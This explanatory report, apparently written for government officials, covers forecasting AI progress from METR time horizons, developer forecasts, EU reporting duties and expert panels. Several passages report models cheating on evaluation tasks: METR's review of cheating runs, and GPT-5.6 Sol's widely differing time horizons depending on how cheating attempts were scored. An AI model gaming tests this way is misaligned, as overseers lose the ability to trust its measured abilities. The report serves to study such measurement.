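METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. **Time skilled people.** METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so two people who took two hours and eight hours would give a length of four hours. For some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates instead.
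2. **Run the model.** METR adjusts the model's tools on a small practice set, then runs it six times on each task in a larger set.
3. **Look for cheating.** Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and change the scores where necessary.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. **Read off the time horizons.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

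The curve can be written as:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (*H*₅₀ ÷ *L*)^*b*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *L*, *H*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the left side equals 4, so the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one if *b* is 1, and a smaller fraction if *b* is less than 1.

An 80% time horizon of eight hours describes a model's average success rate across tasks of that length, and its chance of success on any one of them can be higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A department that wants to use AI for a particular job would still have to test it on that job.

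METR thinks its task lengths are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the people it pays are new to each project. But leaving out people who failed makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

### How fast time horizons have grown

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The older tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by almost a fifth.

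The choice of starting year matters even more. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* uses METR's results up to April 2026 and finds that the 50% time horizon doubled every 188 days over the whole series, but every 129 days since 2023. METR says the trend for the 80% time horizon is very similar. The AI Security Institute estimated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Claude Mythos Preview is included.

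If growth continues at a constant rate, the time horizon after a time *t* is:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

*H*₀ is the time horizon at the start and *T* is the doubling time. To estimate the date, an official works out how many doublings separate the current time horizon from the milestone and multiplies that number by *T* to get the time remaining.

### The eight-hour milestone, as estimated on 8 May 2026

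On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, the longest so far. An eight-hour horizon would be 2.58 times as long, which takes 1.37 doublings.

| Doubling time | Reason to use it | Time to eight hours | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, as published in January | 122 days | 7 September 2026 |
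| 4 months | METR's 80% trend since late 2024, with Mythos Preview | 5.5 months | About 21 October 2026 |
| 207 days | Close to the seven-month trend since 2019 | 283 days | 15 February 2027 |

With 237 days left in the year and 1.37 doublings needed, a model would reach the milestone by 31 December 2026 if the doubling time was under about 173 days, or 5.7 months. The recent trends met that condition, but the long-run trend did not. The official therefore had to decide how likely the faster growth since 2024 was to last until the end of the year.

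The starting figure is also uncertain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at four hours. If that is right, eight hours is one doubling away, and even the long-run trend would reach it in early December.

### Turning a spread of doubling times into a probability

An official can turn these dates into a probability by stating how likely different doubling times are. Suppose the official's central estimate of the doubling time is 4.2 months, with a 10% chance that it is under 2.5 months and a 10% chance that it is over 7 months. If the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve, the chance that the doubling time is under 5.7 months is about 78%.

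That figure assumes a starting point of exactly 3 hours 6 minutes. If the true starting point was two hours, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2026 would be 42%, and if it was four hours, 94%. An official who gave the published starting point a 50% probability and the other two 25% each would estimate the overall chance at about 73%.

The same calculation can make the official far too confident about later dates. The milestone's actual deadline is 31 December 2027, which was 602 days away. The milestone would miss it only if the doubling time exceeded 14 months, which is less than 1% likely under the official's spread. But the spread covers only uncertainty about the doubling time, not the chance of a long halt in development or of METR being unable to test the best model, so the official should not tell ministers that the milestone is 99% certain.

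Forecasters who know the measurements well have also chosen spreads that were too narrow. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she had set her median higher in case growth was speeding up. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

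### What METR has published since

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with new evaluations of public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

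Faisal does not give the success rate for the working-week figure. METR's headline figures usually use a 50% success rate, and if this one does too, Astra's 50% time horizon would be 40 hours. METR had estimated Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, at least five times its 80% time horizon. At a ratio of five, Astra's 80% time horizon would be about eight hours.

Naam's figures allow another rough estimate. He uses a rule of thumb to convert scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into time horizons, which gives an 80% time horizon of just under nine hours. That is 33 times the 16 minutes he calculates for real tasks at OpenAI.

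Both estimates are close to the milestone, so a model may have reached it by late 2026, well before the date the long-run trend gave. From the May starting point, a four-month doubling time gives about six hours for 3 September, when OpenAI launched Astra, and an 89-day doubling time gives almost eight hours. But the conversions are too rough to show whether a model has reached the milestone, and the milestone's rules require METR's own estimate.

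### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model well only if some tasks are too hard for it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and its 50% time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR emphasized to readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy." If time horizons double every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes about 15 months.

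When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% time horizon was well below that limit, so the estimate for the eight-hour milestone was better supported than an estimate for 50% reliability would have been. However, METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so problems with the longest tasks also affect the 80% figure.

Long tasks are rare because timing people on them is expensive. According to METR, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set under timed conditions, and the other lengths were estimates. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than $1 million. A government could pay for this and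 get a better measurement at a small fraction of the cost of a testing institute.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. For AI systems, difficulty barely rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but it rose steadily after that. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

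This gives a reason to expect slower growth than the recent trend. The best 80% time horizon only reached about half an hour in late 2025, so part of the fast growth before then took place in a range where extra task length made little difference. But the best published figure rose from 1 hour 10 minutes in March 2026 to 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so growth did not slow as soon as models left that range.

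### Three time horizons for one model

In June METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, from the strictest scoring to the most lenient. METR did not consider the results robust.

At a four-month doubling time, going from a time horizon of 11.3 hours to one of 270 hours would take about 18 months, so the scoring rule mattered more than any plausible error in the doubling time. If the estimates under the three scoring rules are 50% time horizons, dividing them by five gives 80% time horizons of very roughly 2, 14 and 54 hours. The model would then have passed the eight-hour milestone in June under either of the looser rules, and fallen two doublings short under the strictest.

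The milestone's rules count a cheating attempt as a failure, so the lowest figure is the relevant one. An official who saw only the highest figure might tell ministers that AI could already do weeks of programming unaided. The lowest figure can understate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. To find out, testers would have to fix the loophole and run the task again.

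### Changes in the rate of growth

A constant doubling time is only an assumption, and there are arguments that it will lengthen and others that it will shorten. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on the January update, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. The amount used this way can grow very fast while it is a small part of the total, but once it is a sizeable part, it can only grow about as fast as the total. If the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is right, this slowdown had not yet shown up.

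The case for faster growth is that AI now helps build its successors. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. The cause matters for forecasts because spending cannot keep rising at the same rate indefinitely, but help from AI could grow as models improve.

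Changes in the doubling time affect distant milestones much more than near ones. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 3 hours 6 minutes, the trend would reach eight hours in 5.3 months, instead of 5.5 with a constant doubling time. It would reach 160 hours, roughly a month of work, in 18 months instead of 23. Trend calculations are therefore most useful for milestones one or two doublings away.

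### Pauses in development

The growth formula also assumes that development never stops. If the leading developers all paused, the estimated date would be later by about the length of the pause. With a four-month doubling time, the estimate for the eight-hour milestone was 21 October, 71 days before the end of the year, so a pause of more than ten weeks would have pushed it into 2027. If only one company paused, the delay would be shorter, or there would be none if a competitor was close behind.

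A cancelled release is harder to interpret. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. By late November it had released a later version, which Zvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anyone who followed only public releases would have seen progress stop and then resume, though development probably continued throughout.

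### How UK AISI's cyber trend changed

The AI Security Institute's work on hacking shows how quickly a carefully measured trend can go out of date. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and the institute said in May that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

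The difference between the two doubling times would have moved a forecast by about 16 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. An official who started from that model would have expected an eight-hour time horizon around January 2029 with the first doubling time and around September 2027 with the second. Mythos Preview was already completing the institute's few tasks of that length by May 2026, so both forecasts were probably more than a year too late.

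The institute had checked how much its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This check shows how well the trend fits past models, but not whether the next model will follow it. An official who treated 4.1 to 5.0 months as the full range of uncertainty would have been badly surprised, which is why the earlier calculation used a range of 2.5 to seven months.

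A separate study using different tasks also found that growth sped up, though it measured a different rate. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models' hacking ability with METR's method and the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

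### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly have answers that software can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. For the November update, METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

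Naam argues that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in real research. From the companies' published data, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that METR's figures are higher by factors of 33 and 41. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task, which Naam says could account for a factor of up to ten. The size of the gaps depends on his rule of thumb for converting index scores, so they are less certain than the companies' own figures.

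Officials can also extend the trend in AI's success on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 13% of research tasks of four to eight hours in March 2026 and 35% in October. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, it is better to extend the odds of success, which rose from about 0.15 to 0.54 in those seven months. At the same rate, the odds would reach 4, or 80% success, after about 11 more months, in September 2027. This estimate uses only two data points from the company's own measurements, and many of the tasks are shorter than eight hours. Still, officials who plan for AI to do a day of real research should expect it perhaps a year later than METR's tasks suggest.

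### What earlier data are worth

An official with access to unreleased models can start the calculation from a more recent point. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, in two months. If the best public model has an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, an unreleased model two months ahead of it on the trend would have one of about 4 hours 23 minutes.

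If the official had tested such a model on 8 May, they would have found only 0.87 of a doubling remaining, and the estimated date would have moved from 21 October to late August. With the same spread of doubling times, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2026 would have risen from 78% to 97%. If the test had shown no improvement over the public model, the official would instead have had early evidence of a slowdown.

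Even the public figure was added to METR's chart 73 days after Anthropic started using an early version of Mythos Preview, on 24 February. If the version METR tested was about as capable as that early one, the official should have counted from February, because the milestone includes unreleased models. All three doubling times in the table would then have put the milestone in 2026, with the slowest giving 4 December.

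Private data can also show a change in the rate of growth before public data does. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three internal models that were better than any public one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. If the doubling time had halved from four months to two, a model would get from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in under three months. Officials who waited for public results could lose most of that time before they noticed the change.

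## Forecasts made by the developers themselves

A developer can extrapolate the same trends as a government official, but from newer results. It knows how its unreleased models perform, when its next data centre will open and how much computing power it plans to use for the next training run. It might see a milestone coming months before anyone outside the company.

A company that predicts an automated researcher by March 2028 can also change the outcome, by moving staff and chips to that project or by pausing it. It also wants to be believed, since an early date may attract investors, while predicting a late one may keep regulators away. Officials should treat a company's forecast partly as information about its plans, and read it separately from forecasts by people with no stake in the result.

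### The EU's duty to estimate timelines

Companies that choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice must forecast their progress. No American state law on frontier AI requires this. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers of danger, usually defined by what a model can do. Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

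The duty covers models the company will have, whether or not it plans to release them, so a forecast could warn officials about a model meant only for internal use. Companies must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year, considering how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. Whenever they update a framework, they must record what changed and why, so an official can see when a company moved a date and ask what it had learned.

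The Code also states that the AI Office will understand information about future plans to be subject to change. This makes it safer for a company to be candid, because missing a forecast date doesn't break a commitment. But the company also faces few consequences for a careless forecast.

The wording allows forecasts that nobody can score. If a company estimates "one to three years" and crosses the tier after 40 months, the estimate can be scored only if the company also said how likely the range was to contain the true date. Each company also defines its own tiers, so two companies that both expect to reach "the next tier" in a year may expect very different models.

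In March 2026, the companies that signed the Code discussed forecasting at the third meeting of their taskforce with the European Commission. They considered several methods, including combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### What companies publish

Companies publish more about risk tiers than about when their models will reach them. The framework that xAI (2026) published in June follows the Code closely. In it, xAI lists "forecasting of general trends" among its methods and says that staff review the tiers for each risk when they decide whether a model is acceptable. The sections on analysing and accepting risk give no date or probability for reaching the next tier.

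Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on safety goals, risk reports and governance, but none on when the company expects to reach higher thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, with a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. An official could infer from the announcement that the threshold might be near, but not whether Anthropic expected to cross it in three months or in eighteen.

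These gaps do not show that either company has broken the Code, because the AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks. Officials in Brussels may therefore have dates that officials in London or Washington lack.

### What a usable entry looks like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a template for the timeline section. The company fills in the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within a certain number of months. It then gives the dates by which it thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it will have done so. It also states its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

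A company that had already passed METR's example tier for hacking might fill in the template like this:

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Next tier | A model solves half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert 40 hours |
| Probability | 60% within 12 months |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 4, 10 and 30 months |
| Justification | Results of the last four models on the same challenges |
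| Assumptions | The next data centre opens on time; no pause lasts longer than three months |
| Uncertainty | Only six challenges take an expert more than 20 hours |

An official can immediately check whether the forecast's probabilities are consistent. A 60% chance within 12 months fits a 50th percentile of 10 months, but a 40% chance would contradict it. The official can also ask for the four models' results, and will know to revise the forecast if the data centre opens late.

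The entry's usefulness depends on how well the tier is defined. A model reaches METR's example tier for AI research either by completing realistic machine-learning projects of eight hours or more with 50% reliability, or by making researchers more than twice as fast. Testers could measure the first directly, but the second is much harder to establish, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed. The first is also easier to meet than the eight-hour milestone, which requires 80% reliability. A company could therefore correctly forecast that it would cross METR's tier this year and still be several months from the milestone.

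### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

Companies also volunteer forecasts. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for the government's AI Action Plan, with a prediction about "powerful AI". It defined this as AI systems that:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- can use every interface available to a person doing digital work;
- can reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks;
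- can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Few companies have told a government so specifically what they expected to build. But Anthropic worded the date in three different ways, two in the submission and one in its public announcement.

| Wording | Source | When it could be shown to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Submission | Never, if "could" means only that it is possible |
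| It "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Announcement | Around the middle of 2027 |
| It "will be built during this Administration" | Submission | 20 January 2029, when the President's term ends |

An official who read only the announcement would have prepared for a date up to two years earlier than an official who relied on the submission's introduction. None of the three includes a probability, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic considered its date slightly more likely than not or almost certain.

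Anthropic's prediction was still open by late 2026, and its definition would make it hard to settle. Testers can check whether a model can use a computer or work for days without help. But there is no agreed test of whether it matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and Anthropic did not say who would judge. Prizewinners are known for a few exceptional discoveries, which exam questions would not capture.

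The submission asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of additional power for the AI industry by 2027 and much wider use of AI in government. An early date made all of these look more urgent, and Anthropic stood to gain from them. However, the company also asked the government to build up its capacity to test models, and said the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed such risks. The forecast supported some requests that could burden Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the date was only a sales pitch.

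In the same submission, Anthropic also projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. This forecast got less attention but is much easier to check, because officials can compare it with grid connections and construction records without the company's help.

### OpenAI's two research goals

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI in a post (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The company wanted an automated AI research intern "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the specialised chips used for AI) by September 2026, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal".

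A goal is different from a forecast, because a company can sensibly aim for something it has only a 30% chance of achieving. Altman gave no probability. The announcement was still useful to officials, who learned 11 months ahead that a leading developer was organising its work around automating research.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not mention the number of chips. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

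Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its staff use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all day adds the same amount to the total whether or not it produces anything useful.

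The success rates are better evidence, and they are lower than the announcement might suggest. OpenAI's latest estimate is that agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length. If the same share applied to the latest estimate, agents would have completed fewer than 18% of the tasks unaided. Tasks that take a few days are presumably harder.

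Outside evidence for OpenAI's claim is indirect. The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks lasting about a working week supports it, but those were test tasks with clear instructions. Naam's estimate that OpenAI's models reach 80% reliability only on real tasks of about 16 minutes is evidence against it, though the estimate relies on the company's data. The claim is probably true if "intern" means a system that can complete some multi-day tasks with a person's help, but the evidence does not support it if the system has to do so dependably.

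The second goal is even less settled. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman's reply to a question about artificial general intelligence in October 2025, in which he said the aim was to have a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. The September 2026 post refers to a researcher that "can work under human supervision". One system could fit both descriptions, but a system that needed frequent correction might fit only the later one. If OpenAI writes the definition in early 2028, it will do so already knowing what its models can do.

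### How a developer can change its own forecast

OpenAI called its progress towards the second goal "strong". But on the same weekend, Pachocki called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). If companies followed his advice, OpenAI could miss its March 2028 target even if its technical judgement was sound.

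OpenAI had already slowed some of its work. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total barely changed. A pause on one model may therefore delay a milestone by less than the length of the pause, because researchers use the chips for other work.

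An official can separate a company's technical judgement from its decisions by asking how likely a milestone is with and without the planned training, and how likely that training is to happen. Suppose the company sees a 70% chance of reaching the milestone by the deadline if training goes ahead and a 10% chance if it does not, and puts the chance of training going ahead at 80%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%, or 58%. If the company then announces a long pause, the official can lower the estimate to about 10% without waiting for a new forecast.

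### Turning a goal into a forecast that can be scored

A forecast can be scored if it has a fixed definition, a probability, a date and a judge outside the company. OpenAI's second goal could become such a forecast with rules like these:

| Term | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | Given only a research question and a computing budget, the system completes at least 10 of 20 machine-learning projects that each take a skilled researcher four weeks. Nobody directs it along the way. |
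| Probability | OpenAI states one now, such as 40%, and another that assumes no long pause. |
| Date | The system must exist by 31 March 2028. The judge has until 30 June to report. |
| Judge | An outside evaluator chooses projects that OpenAI has not seen, and reviewers rate the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. |
| Changes | OpenAI can update its probability at any time, but the original forecast and definition stay on record. |

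OpenAI might object that four weeks or 10 projects is the wrong standard. It could propose another, as long as it did so before seeing the results. The test would be expensive because people would have to complete similar projects for comparison. Officials might therefore reserve it for the few milestones that would change policy.

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because an event with a 40% chance often happens. The EU's duty could produce a longer record. If 10 companies each forecast four risks, the AI Office would have 40 entries. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the company would cross the tier before its 10th-percentile date in about four of them. If this happened in 15, the companies would be systematically underestimating the pace of progress, and officials should move the remaining dates earlier. The entries would not be fully independent, though, because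 one advance in training methods could make many of the crossings happen sooner.

### Pooling companies' forecasts

Pooling several companies' forecasts into an average may cancel out some individual errors, because each company sees only its own unreleased results. Companies may also be more candid if outsiders can't tell which forecast is whose. But officials usually want to know when the first company will cross a threshold, and an average can obscure that.

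Suppose five companies put their chances of building a model with a dangerous hacking ability within a year at 90%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10%. The average is 30% and the median is 15%. But the chance that at least one of them will build such a model is at least 90% if the most confident company's estimate is right, and about 95% if all five estimates are right and the results are independent. The average would also be 30% if all five companies had answered 30%, so an official who saw only the average could not tell whether one company was close to building such a model.

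Pooling also protects secrets poorly when there are few companies. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have duties for systemic risk, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. If five companies' forecasts average 30%, the one that answered 10% can work out that the other four average 35%. If the leader had raised its forecast from 30% to 90% since the last round, the average would have jumped by 12 points, and its rivals would have guessed that something had happened. With 15 companies, the same change would move the average by only four points, which would hide it better from both rivals and officials.

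The Code lets a company take pooled forecasts into account in its own estimate. The leader in the example might therefore cite the industry average of 30% even if its own test results pointed to 90%. That would stretch the Code's wording, which refers to when the company itself will have such a model, but the AI Office would notice only if it had asked for the company's own forecast before pooling.

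The AI Office could avoid much of this by collecting each forecast in confidence and pooling them itself. The Code already preserves commercial confidentiality, so companies don't need an average to keep their figures from competitors. The office could then publish a rounded probability that at least one company will cross a threshold, but it would first have to ask all the companies to forecast the same one. Each company currently has to predict when it will pass its own highest tier, so a company far behind the frontier could report a 90% chance of reaching a level that the leaders passed a year ago.

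## Forecasts from expert panels and prediction platforms

Officials can also get forecasts from people who do not build frontier models. Some of them answer surveys on expert panels, some post probabilities on public platforms, and some publish their own forecasting models. Most have never seen an unreleased AI model, but they have less at stake than developers do, and officials can check many of their track records.

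### How a panel recruits and questions experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set out how it works:

1. **Recruitment.** The institute lists people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. In the first three surveys, 339 of these experts took part, along with 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusual accuracy, and about 1,400 members of the public.
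2. **Questions.** Each month members answer five or six questions that come with background data and resolution criteria. They give a probability for a yes-or-no question. For a quantity, they usually give a low, middle and high estimate, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the true value will be lower.
3. **Payment.** Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons.
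4. **Weighting.** If one kind of person is more likely to reply, the institute gives that group's answers less weight.
5. **Summary.** The institute reports the median, so half the panel gave a higher answer and half a lower one.

Weighting matters most for staff at the leading AI companies, who made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who replied. The institute roughly doubled their weight, and its main results barely changed. But weighting cannot show what the staff who declined would have said, and they may know the most about unreleased models.

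A median can also hide wide disagreement. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress, a mistake that is easy to repeat. A member who is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" may think there is no chance that most of them will. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

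### Superforecasters and platforms

Most of LEAP's superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. The others did very well on a public site, Good Judgment Open. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But superforecasters earned this record mostly on geopolitical questions, which may be poor preparation for judging a fast-moving technology.

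A platform such as Metaculus lets anyone make a forecast and change it at any time. It combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Suppose three people gave a milestone a 20%, 30% and 40% chance months ago, and two people this week said 80% and 85%. The plain median is 40%. If each recent forecast counts twice, the median becomes 80%. An official who sees such a jump should check whether many people changed their minds or only a few new forecasters arrived. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a chance of roughly 40%.

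Adding more forecasters does not always improve accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain, while a team of all 274 programs trailed by 12 points. Officials could use the best programs to cheaply update forecasts on hundreds of routine questions and keep human forecasters for the few questions that matter most.

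### The Brier score and calibration

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a model will reach a milestone this year, and it does. The score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the same forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will pause training, and it does not, the score is (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09. The average of the two scores is 0.05. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

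Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. But scores are only comparable on the same questions, because easy questions produce better scores. On one of the institute's leaderboards in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

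Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 20 of 100 milestones arrive on time. Someone who gives every milestone a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), but gives officials no idea which milestones to prepare for. Someone who gives 60% to 25 of the milestones, of which 15 arrive on time, and 7% to the other 75, of which five do, is about as well calibrated but shows officials which milestones are more likely, and scores 0.11.

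### The panel of April and May 2026

LEAP asked about METR's time horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers:

| Group | Best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year by which eight hours is at least 50% likely |
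|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR recorded a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With almost eight months of the year left, this was already above the public's median forecast and only 9% below the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. Even if the best time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would have passed 3.4 hours within another month.

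The experts' forecast matches an extension of the long-run trend. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year takes 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. The recent data supported a doubling time of four months, which would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours.

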